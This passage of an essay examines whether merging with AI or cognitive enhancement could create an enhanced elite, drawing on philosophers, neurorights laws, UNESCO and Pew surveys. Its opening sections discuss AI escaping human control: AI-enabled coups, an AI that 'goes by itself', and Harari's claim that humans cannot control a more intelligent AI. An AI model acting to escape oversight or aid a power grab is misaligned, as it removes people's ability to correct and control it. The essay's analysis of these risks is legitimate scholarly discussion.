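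But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither can survive without the other. An AI on a company's servers can run without any particular user and serve millions of others at the same time, so it has no comparable reason to keep that user's wants central. Musk himself said that if the connection is too slow, "the AI is just going to go by itself".

Rule by owners can also turn into rule by AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust the AI to do it, and could not easily use people to keep it under control. The plotter would have removed the soldiers and officials who might have noticed that something was wrong. An elite that wanted to keep power would therefore have a selfish reason to leave other people in important jobs.

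Designing AI to reduce one of these dangers can increase the other. A system that always obeys its owner could help with a coup. A system that can refuse its owner is safer in that respect, but it has to refuse in the right cases, and a system that refused everyone would already have escaped human control. Training AI to obey the law and to accept correction from more than one institution is an attempt to avoid both dangers. It will work only if developers can reliably instil such limits, and the people Mills interviewed worry about whether they can.

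### Harari in 2017 and 2026

Harari has talked about both a human elite and AI from the start, but his emphasis has moved from the elite to AI. At the end of his talk to the Carnegie Council in February 2017, an audience member cited Musk's recent remark about people becoming house cats for AI and asked who would control the algorithms. Harari answered that people would very likely stay in control in the short term, but that authority might later shift "even from the elite to the algorithms". He gave the example of a bank that refuses a loan on an algorithm's recommendation. The bank cannot explain the decision, but it follows the algorithm because the algorithm is usually right.

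In that version, people lose control by deferring to a system they don't understand. By 2026 Harari was describing systems that act for themselves. In July he told El País that a knife cannot decide whether to cut salad or kill someone, but an AI weapon could choose its own target and even invent a new weapon (Jiménez Barca, 2026, *Yuval Noah Harari*). At an event in London on 5 October, he said that no less intelligent entity has ever controlled a more intelligent one. He said that chickens do not control humans, and that the gap between humans and AI is likely to be at least as big. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that fascism is not the worst case because "fascism is still human".

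His generalisation about intelligence is too strong, though the exceptions give little reason to think that people could control something as far above them as they are above chickens. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, makes infected mice less afraid of cats, which helps it reach the cats it needs to breed in, but it evolved this ability over a very long time. Voters and shareholders often control people cleverer than they are, but voters are not far behind the people they elect.

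In Harari's later view, no human ends up in charge, so the division between superhumans and useless people in his original argument becomes at most a stage along the way. In 2017 a government could have responded to Harari by making upgrades available to everyone, but in 2026 equal access to upgrades would no longer give people power. Harari instead asks companies to stop racing towards superintelligence and use existing AI for things like medicine and transport.

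Harari now accepts the advocates' claims that AI may surpass people and that people may lose control as a result, but his comparison with chickens also counts against merging as a remedy. A very fast connection to a farmer's brain would not give a chicken control of the farm, and a similar connection to AI might not give people control either.

The older objection still has some force for the period before AI takes control, if it ever does. "Right now, we are still in control," Harari said in London, and he thinks the right decisions could keep it that way. But control is already uneven, because a few companies and governments decide how capable the next models will be and who may use them. They will have that power whether or not anyone merges with AI.

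## Equal rights and equal access

The objection also assumes that legal equality and public provision would not prevent a split. People with greater abilities might gain greater rights, or everyone might keep the same rights while only some could get the technology.

### Whether greater ability justifies greater rights

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama fears that enhancement could undermine equal rights. *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement* (Bognar, 2025) quotes his question about what would happen to political rights if we could breed some people "with saddles on their backs, and others with boots and spurs". Fukuyama was reversing a line by Thomas Jefferson, who wrote in 1826 that most people were not born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few with spurs to ride them.

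In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama argues that people have equal rights because they share a human essence, which makes their differences in race, sex and intelligence irrelevant. He thinks this essence depends on human genes. If enhancement changed it for some people, they would no longer share the basis for equal rights with everyone else.

This argument hardly applies to merger with AI, because putting an electrode in the cortex doesn't change a person's genes. Bognar rejects it even for genetic enhancement, calling it an error to think that genes define a distinct human nature. Fukuyama's political worry is harder to dismiss. Rulers have often justified denying people rights by claiming that those people were inferior, and the claim would be more persuasive if it were true. But even if Fukuyama is right about how enhanced people would behave, they might not be justified in denying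 others rights.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan asks whether an enhanced human could have a higher moral status than ordinary humans, much as most people think a child has a higher status than a rat. A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right. Moral status is comparative, so one being with standing may count for more than another.

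He doubts it, because he thinks being a person is a matter of reaching a threshold, like passing a driving test. Anyone who can reason about what to do and answer to others for it is a person, and greater ability brings no extra rights. We already accept that a physicist has no stronger right to life than someone who struggled through school.

In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) replies that the threshold may be weak, so that moderate differences above it don't matter but very large ones could. Similarly, a language school puts students of somewhat different abilities in the same intermediate class but still has an advanced class. The equality of everyone alive today can't rule out a higher status, because nobody alive today is far outside the human range.

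A higher status could mean stronger protection against being sacrificed. Agar cites Jeff McMahan's argument that this protection comes in degrees, since most people would accept the deaths of a few power-plant workers to save a town from a nuclear accident. If saving a thousand lives were enough to justify sacrificing one ordinary person, it might take saving a million to justify sacrificing someone of higher status.

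Buchanan objects that nobody has described what would qualify a being for this. Agar answers that we shouldn't expect to be able to describe it, because beings who lack a mental capacity usually can't understand it. He thinks we would have to defer to the enhanced, much as he defers to mathematicians who say that 0.999... equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

Agar is right about thresholds, but his case for deferring to the enhanced is weak. Mathematicians have no stake in whether 0.999... equals 1, whereas the enhanced would be judging their own privileges. Agar asks only that they be sincere, but many slave owners sincerely believed they were entitled to their privileges. Agar himself thinks it would be wrong to create such beings, because their needs would take precedence over ours and we have no duty to bring those needs into existence.

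Gray (2020) argues in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* that enhancement could even lower moral status, because people's lack of control over their own minds makes them vulnerable and the enhanced would probably have much more control. Someone who could switch off pain at will would indeed have a weaker claim to the last dose of morphine. If status depends on how badly things can go for someone, being more intelligent does not obviously raise it.

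Merging with AI creates a further problem for the view that rights should depend on ability. Most of a merged person's extra intelligence would come from an AI running on a company's computers. If that intelligence raised the person's moral status, they would gain status by buying a better subscription and lose it when a payment failed. And if intelligence alone were enough, the AI would have a stronger claim to superior rights than the person merged with it.

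### Wikler's argument about competence

The philosopher Daniel Wikler makes an argument that doesn't require anyone to have a higher moral status. In *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), he asks whether an enhanced majority could justifiably limit everyone else's freedom for their own good. Roughly, it goes like this:

1. Societies let competent adults run their own lives, but restrict people who cannot manage, in order to protect them.

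2. Whether someone can manage depends on how difficult their society makes ordinary tasks such as signing a contract or handling money.

3. An enhanced majority could arrange society to suit its own abilities, making those tasks much harder.

People who are competent today could become incompetent without changing. The majority would then have the same reason to restrict them that we have to restrict people with severe cognitive disabilities.

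Premise 2 seems right, and it makes the argument more troubling than Fukuyama's, because a threshold protects people only if it stays where it is. But the conclusion doesn't follow. If the majority has made contracts too difficult for other people, it can offer simpler contracts or help people understand them, and it should try both before taking away anyone's right to sign. Disability law has been moving in this direction. The UN's 2006 disability convention, which most countries have ratified, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires governments to support them in using it. An unenhanced person might also get much of that support from an ordinary AI assistant.

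Wikler also imagines most people being enhanced, whereas Harari imagines a small enhanced elite. A small elite could not claim to be merely holding everyone to the usual standard, since most people would fall below that standard.

The argument holds up better as a warning about exclusion. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes the possibility that super-enhanced people would create political arrangements too sophisticated for ordinary humans to take part in, much as adults run democracies that exclude children. Ordinary people could keep all their rights, including the rights to vote and sue, but understand too little of what was going on for those rights to do them much good.

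Past attempts to link political rights to ability have gone badly. Graduates of some British universities had a second vote, which mostly gave extra influence to people who already had plenty, until Parliament abolished it in 1948. In the American South, officials used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and often exempted white citizens. An enhanced elite would set any new test of ability and, like anyone who sets such a test, would have an interest in who passes.

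### Letting it spread, or banning it

Suppose that people keep equal rights and that enhancement works. Governments would then have to decide who may have it and who pays.

One response is to let healthy adults buy enhancements. Reason's *We call for a presumption that mentally competent adults should be able* quotes a 2008 commentary in Nature by neuroscientists and bioethicists who supported this for cognitive drugs. They pointed out that writing, printing, the internet, exercise and sleep also enhance the brain. Some legal scholars defend a right to "cognitive liberty", which *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* describes as both a right to use neurotechnology and a right to refuse it. Kurzweil makes the practical argument that early buyers pay for the research and put up with the faults, and later buyers benefit.

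The two halves of cognitive liberty, the right to enhance and the right to refuse, conflict. When enough people enhance themselves, competition puts pressure on everyone else to do the same, and those who refuse may lose their jobs. A drug that wears off overnight is also a poor model for an implant, which a surgeon has to remove. And a free market does nothing for people who can't pay, so their access depends entirely on prices falling quickly.

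A ban would prevent that competition, and it would be easiest to pass now, while there are no enhanced people to lobby against it. Bognar sets out a case for a ban based on relational equality, the view that justice requires citizens to treat one another as equals, without domination. If large differences in ability would eventually let one group dominate another, the state has a reason to prevent those differences.

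But a ban on enhancement would deny the benefits to everyone, including poor people who would have got them later and patients whose treatments might have come out of the same research. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, which holds that making the best-off worse off seems pointless when nobody else gains. The objection is weaker here than usual because other people would gain from a ban if the enhanced would otherwise use their advantage to dominate them.

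Critics also say that a ban would drive enhancement abroad. This has already happened with experimental longevity treatments. Americans have flown to Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras, for a gene therapy that no US regulator has approved. People who can afford to go abroad for brain surgery are mostly rich, so a ban they can evade by travelling could create the elite it was meant to prevent.

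How easily people could evade a ban on enhancement would depend on the technology. Nearly every country forbids the sale of kidneys. Some patients travel to buy one anyway, but the bans have kept such purchases from becoming ordinary. An implant should be easier to control than a pill, because its user needs follow-up care, software updates and a connection to an AI, and a government could forbid local companies to provide them. A headset bought online would be much harder to stop. Governments might also exempt their own armies, in which case the first enhanced people would be soldiers.

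A ban on implants would also do nothing about automation, Harari's other route to a powerless majority.

### Allowing only treatment

One compromise is to allow implants for patients and forbid them for healthy people. Fukuyama favours regulation along these lines. It protects clearly valuable uses, such as letting a paralysed person type, and it fits current practice, since medical regulators already approve devices for particular conditions.

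The usual objection is that nobody can say exactly where treatment ends. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* points out that a person may have poor mental abilities without having any disease, because many genes each lower them a little. Abilities also change with age, so if a device gave a woman of 80 the memory she had at 30, a doctor could call it a treatment for decline or an enhancement beyond what is normal at her age. Musk's plan to give paralysed users a faster connection than healthy people have would be both treatment and enhancement.

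Rich people could also buy a diagnosis that qualified them for enhancement. In the American college admissions scandal of 2019, a consultant advised wealthy parents to have their children diagnosed with learning disabilities to get them extra time in exams. A diagnosis that gave access to a better memory would be worth far more than one that gave extra time.

A blurred line between treatment and enhancement can still be useful. Countries need a voting age even though people mature at different ages. The need for surgery helps enforce a treatment-only rule for implants, because surgeons have to justify the risk of opening a healthy person's skull. At present the rule also deprives healthy people of almost nothing, since nobody has shown that an implant would make them more capable. They would lose much more once an implant did, and the rule would become much harder to defend if a safe headset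 had the same effect without surgery.

### Paying for everyone

If enhancement is good for people, the obvious way to make it fair is to provide it to everyone, as governments do with schooling. *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation* argues that people who can't afford enhancement or don't know about it aren't free to choose it, and that fair access would dispel fears of an enhanced elite exploiting everyone else. Society would also gain if enhanced people made more discoveries and paid more tax.

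Equal access could be very expensive. In the slow case of the earlier illustration, surgery and care kept the price of an implant near $35,000, or $3,500 a year if it lasted ten years. At that price, implants for all 270 million American adults would cost about $945 billion a year, nearly as much as the country spends on Medicare, its public health insurance for older people. At $5,000 an implant, which is in the range Musk predicts, they would cost $135 billion a year. A $20-a-month AI subscription for the same people would cost about $65 billion a year at list price, and on present evidence it would improve their abilities far more.

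The paper on Chile also gives a reason not to subsidize enhancement, namely that it is more of a personal wish than a basic need. Voters who don't want an implant may agree. To the extent that the benefits come from having an advantage over other people, they disappear if a subsidy gives everyone the same enhancement.

Bognar raises a different problem, which would remain even if cost were not a barrier. He imagines a liberal democracy where nearly everyone can afford safe, beneficial genetic enhancements. Many people refuse them, as many refused COVID-19 vaccines, because they distrust the government, scientists and large companies. Over generations, those who accept become healthier and more intelligent, while those who refuse fall behind and may form an underclass, even though nobody has oppressed or excluded them.

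Bognar finds that liberal theories offer surprisingly few objections to this outcome. Luck egalitarians, who think justice requires correcting disadvantages that people didn't choose, can't easily say whether refusing enhancement out of distrust is a choice or a result of someone's upbringing. If it is a choice, the state owes the refusers no compensation. If the state limits other people's access to keep everyone equal, it favors some citizens' ideas of a good life over others'.

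His conclusion is too bleak. A state can guarantee people a decent life whether or not their troubles are their own fault, just as hospitals treat smokers. The refusers' children did not make that choice, though they could still choose most brain implants as adults. But the scenario does show that free access would not be enough to prevent a split. People would also have to trust companies that can read or alter their brains, and that trust may be hard to earn.

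### What the rules cover

Most existing law on neurotechnology protects the data that devices collect from the brain. Very little of it concerns who may enhance themselves or who can afford to.

In *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (2017), the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues named augmentation as a priority, alongside privacy and consent, agency and identity, and bias. They warned that enhancement could create new kinds of discrimination, and proposed national and international guidelines to limit enhancement and specify where people may use it. They did not want outright bans, which they thought could push the technology underground. The campaign that grew out of the article includes fair access to mental augmentation among its proposed "neurorights".

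Chile was the first country to act on these ideas. In 2021 it amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The amendment has had an effect in court. Cyprus Mail's *A new frontier of data privacy in the US* (2024) reports that in 2023 Chile's Supreme Court made a neurotechnology company erase the data it had collected from one of its users, the first such order by any court. But the amendment gives nobody a right to an implant. A separate bill on fair access passed the Senate in 2021 and then stalled in the lower house.

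American states have also concentrated on data. Pluribus News counts five with neural-data laws: Colorado and California since 2024, Connecticut and Montana since 2025, and Vermont since 2026. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation told Route Fifty that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana were meant to protect the data itself, not to regulate any AI that might use it (*States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices*, 2025). Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) notes that some 2026 bills would let individuals sue companies. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, as Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*.

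The workplace is where privacy rules are most likely to affect inequality. Johnson (2026), in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*, describes a contest between companies, unions and lawmakers in California over how employers may use data from brain sensors. Older laws on microchip implants may prove just as useful. Since 2006 Wisconsin has forbidden anyone to require another person to have a microchip implanted, and several other states have similar rules. Legislators were thinking of identity tags, but a rule like Wisconsin's could also stop employers from requiring brain implants. It would probably not stop them from quietly preferring applicants who already had one.

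The only major international text that deals directly with enhancement and inequality is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its 194 member states adopted in November 2025. It calls on governments to:

- make the benefits of neurotechnology, especially for health, accessible to all regardless of income or location

- ensure that policies on enhancement do not worsen social inequalities

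- keep devices for non-therapeutic performance away from healthy children

- make any use at work strictly voluntary, with a right to opt out at any time.

The third of these limits children's use of neurotechnology to treatment. For adults, the text leaves the policy open, since a government could try to avoid worsening inequality either by banning enhancement or by paying for it. The text is also not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* points out. The United States, home to Neuralink and Merge Labs, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

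The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a binding treaty that more than 170 countries have joined, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. But it lets governments fulfil this right gradually, as their resources allow, and the United States has never ratified it.

| Rule or proposal | Legally binding | Protects brain data | Deals with access or enhancement |
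|---|---|---|---|
| Yuste and colleagues, 2017 | No | Yes | Yes, proposes limits on enhancement |
| Chile's constitution, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neural-data laws in five US states, 2024–2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| UNESCO's Recommendation, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes, both |
| Wisconsin's microchip law, 2006 | Yes | No | Only forbids compulsory implants |
| Covenant on economic and social rights, 1966 | Yes, for its members | No | General right to benefit from science |

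The privacy laws usefully limit what the owners of the technology can do with it, but a country could enforce all of them perfectly and still have an enhanced elite. Insurance decisions and price controls such as China's do more to determine who gets an implant, but these measures apply only to patients.

### Inequality between countries

National rules, even good ones, do little for people in countries that can't afford the technology. *‘Beyond’ Human Enhancement* criticizes philosophers on both sides of the enhancement debate for largely neglecting developing countries.

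The Next Web's *Brain-computer interfaces could create a new digital divide* warns of "new historical injustices", a phrase it acknowledges China's president, Xi Jinping, used about AI. The article centers on Herbert Sim, the founder of a brain-interface company, and is rather promotional, but it makes the good point that even a cheap headset may require a subscription for its best features.

Xi used the phrase at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The official English text of the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), calls for helping countries of the Global South build their own capacity, narrowing the AI and digital divides, and preventing "new historical injustice in AI". (News reports use the plural, which is probably a matter of translation, since Chinese nouns don't usually mark it.) Xi did not mention brain interfaces.

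His speech also had a diplomatic purpose. He objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which sounds like a complaint about American chip restrictions, and celebrated the founding of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, which is about seven per country per year if divided evenly among the 134 members of the G77, a group of developing countries. Xi also encouraged open models, which anyone can download and which could do much more to spread AI.

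They would do less to spread implants. A clinic in a poor country can download software, but it still needs the device, an operating theatre and a neurosurgeon, and most of sub-Saharan Africa has very few neurosurgeons. The rules that helped to make HIV drugs affordable might not help either. In 2001 World Trade Organization members confirmed that governments may override patents to protect public health. A government could use that power for an implant that treats paralysis, but it would struggle to argue that improving healthy people's memories protects public health.

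### What the public expects

In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 US adults about computer chip implants in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. If the implants became widespread, 57 percent thought the gap between higher- and lower-income Americans would increase, and 10 percent thought it would decrease.

In an earlier Pew survey of 4,726 adults, conducted in March 2016, 73 percent expected inequality to increase because only the wealthy would be able to get brain chips at first. The 2016 question included a reason for inequality to rise, while the later one offered a choice between an increase, a decrease and no change. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that people became less worried, and 57 percent is the better estimate. Both surveys came before Neuralink put its first implant in a person.

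The public has no special knowledge of what implants will cost or do, so these answers are weak evidence about the technology and better evidence about its politics. In the 2021 survey, 56 percent thought widespread use of the chips would be bad for society and 13 percent thought it would be good, but 77 percent favoured using them to help paralysed people move. Many Americans seem to make roughly the distinction between treatment and enhancement that philosophers find hard to define.

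Only 20 percent said they would want such a chip themselves, while 78 percent said they would not. About six in ten thought most people would feel pressure to get one if the chips became widespread. If people's wishes stayed the same, the enhanced would be a minority even if implants were free for everyone, and Wikler's enhanced majority would never exist. As long as elections still decided the law, the unenhanced could then outvote the enhanced on every law about access, rights and employment.
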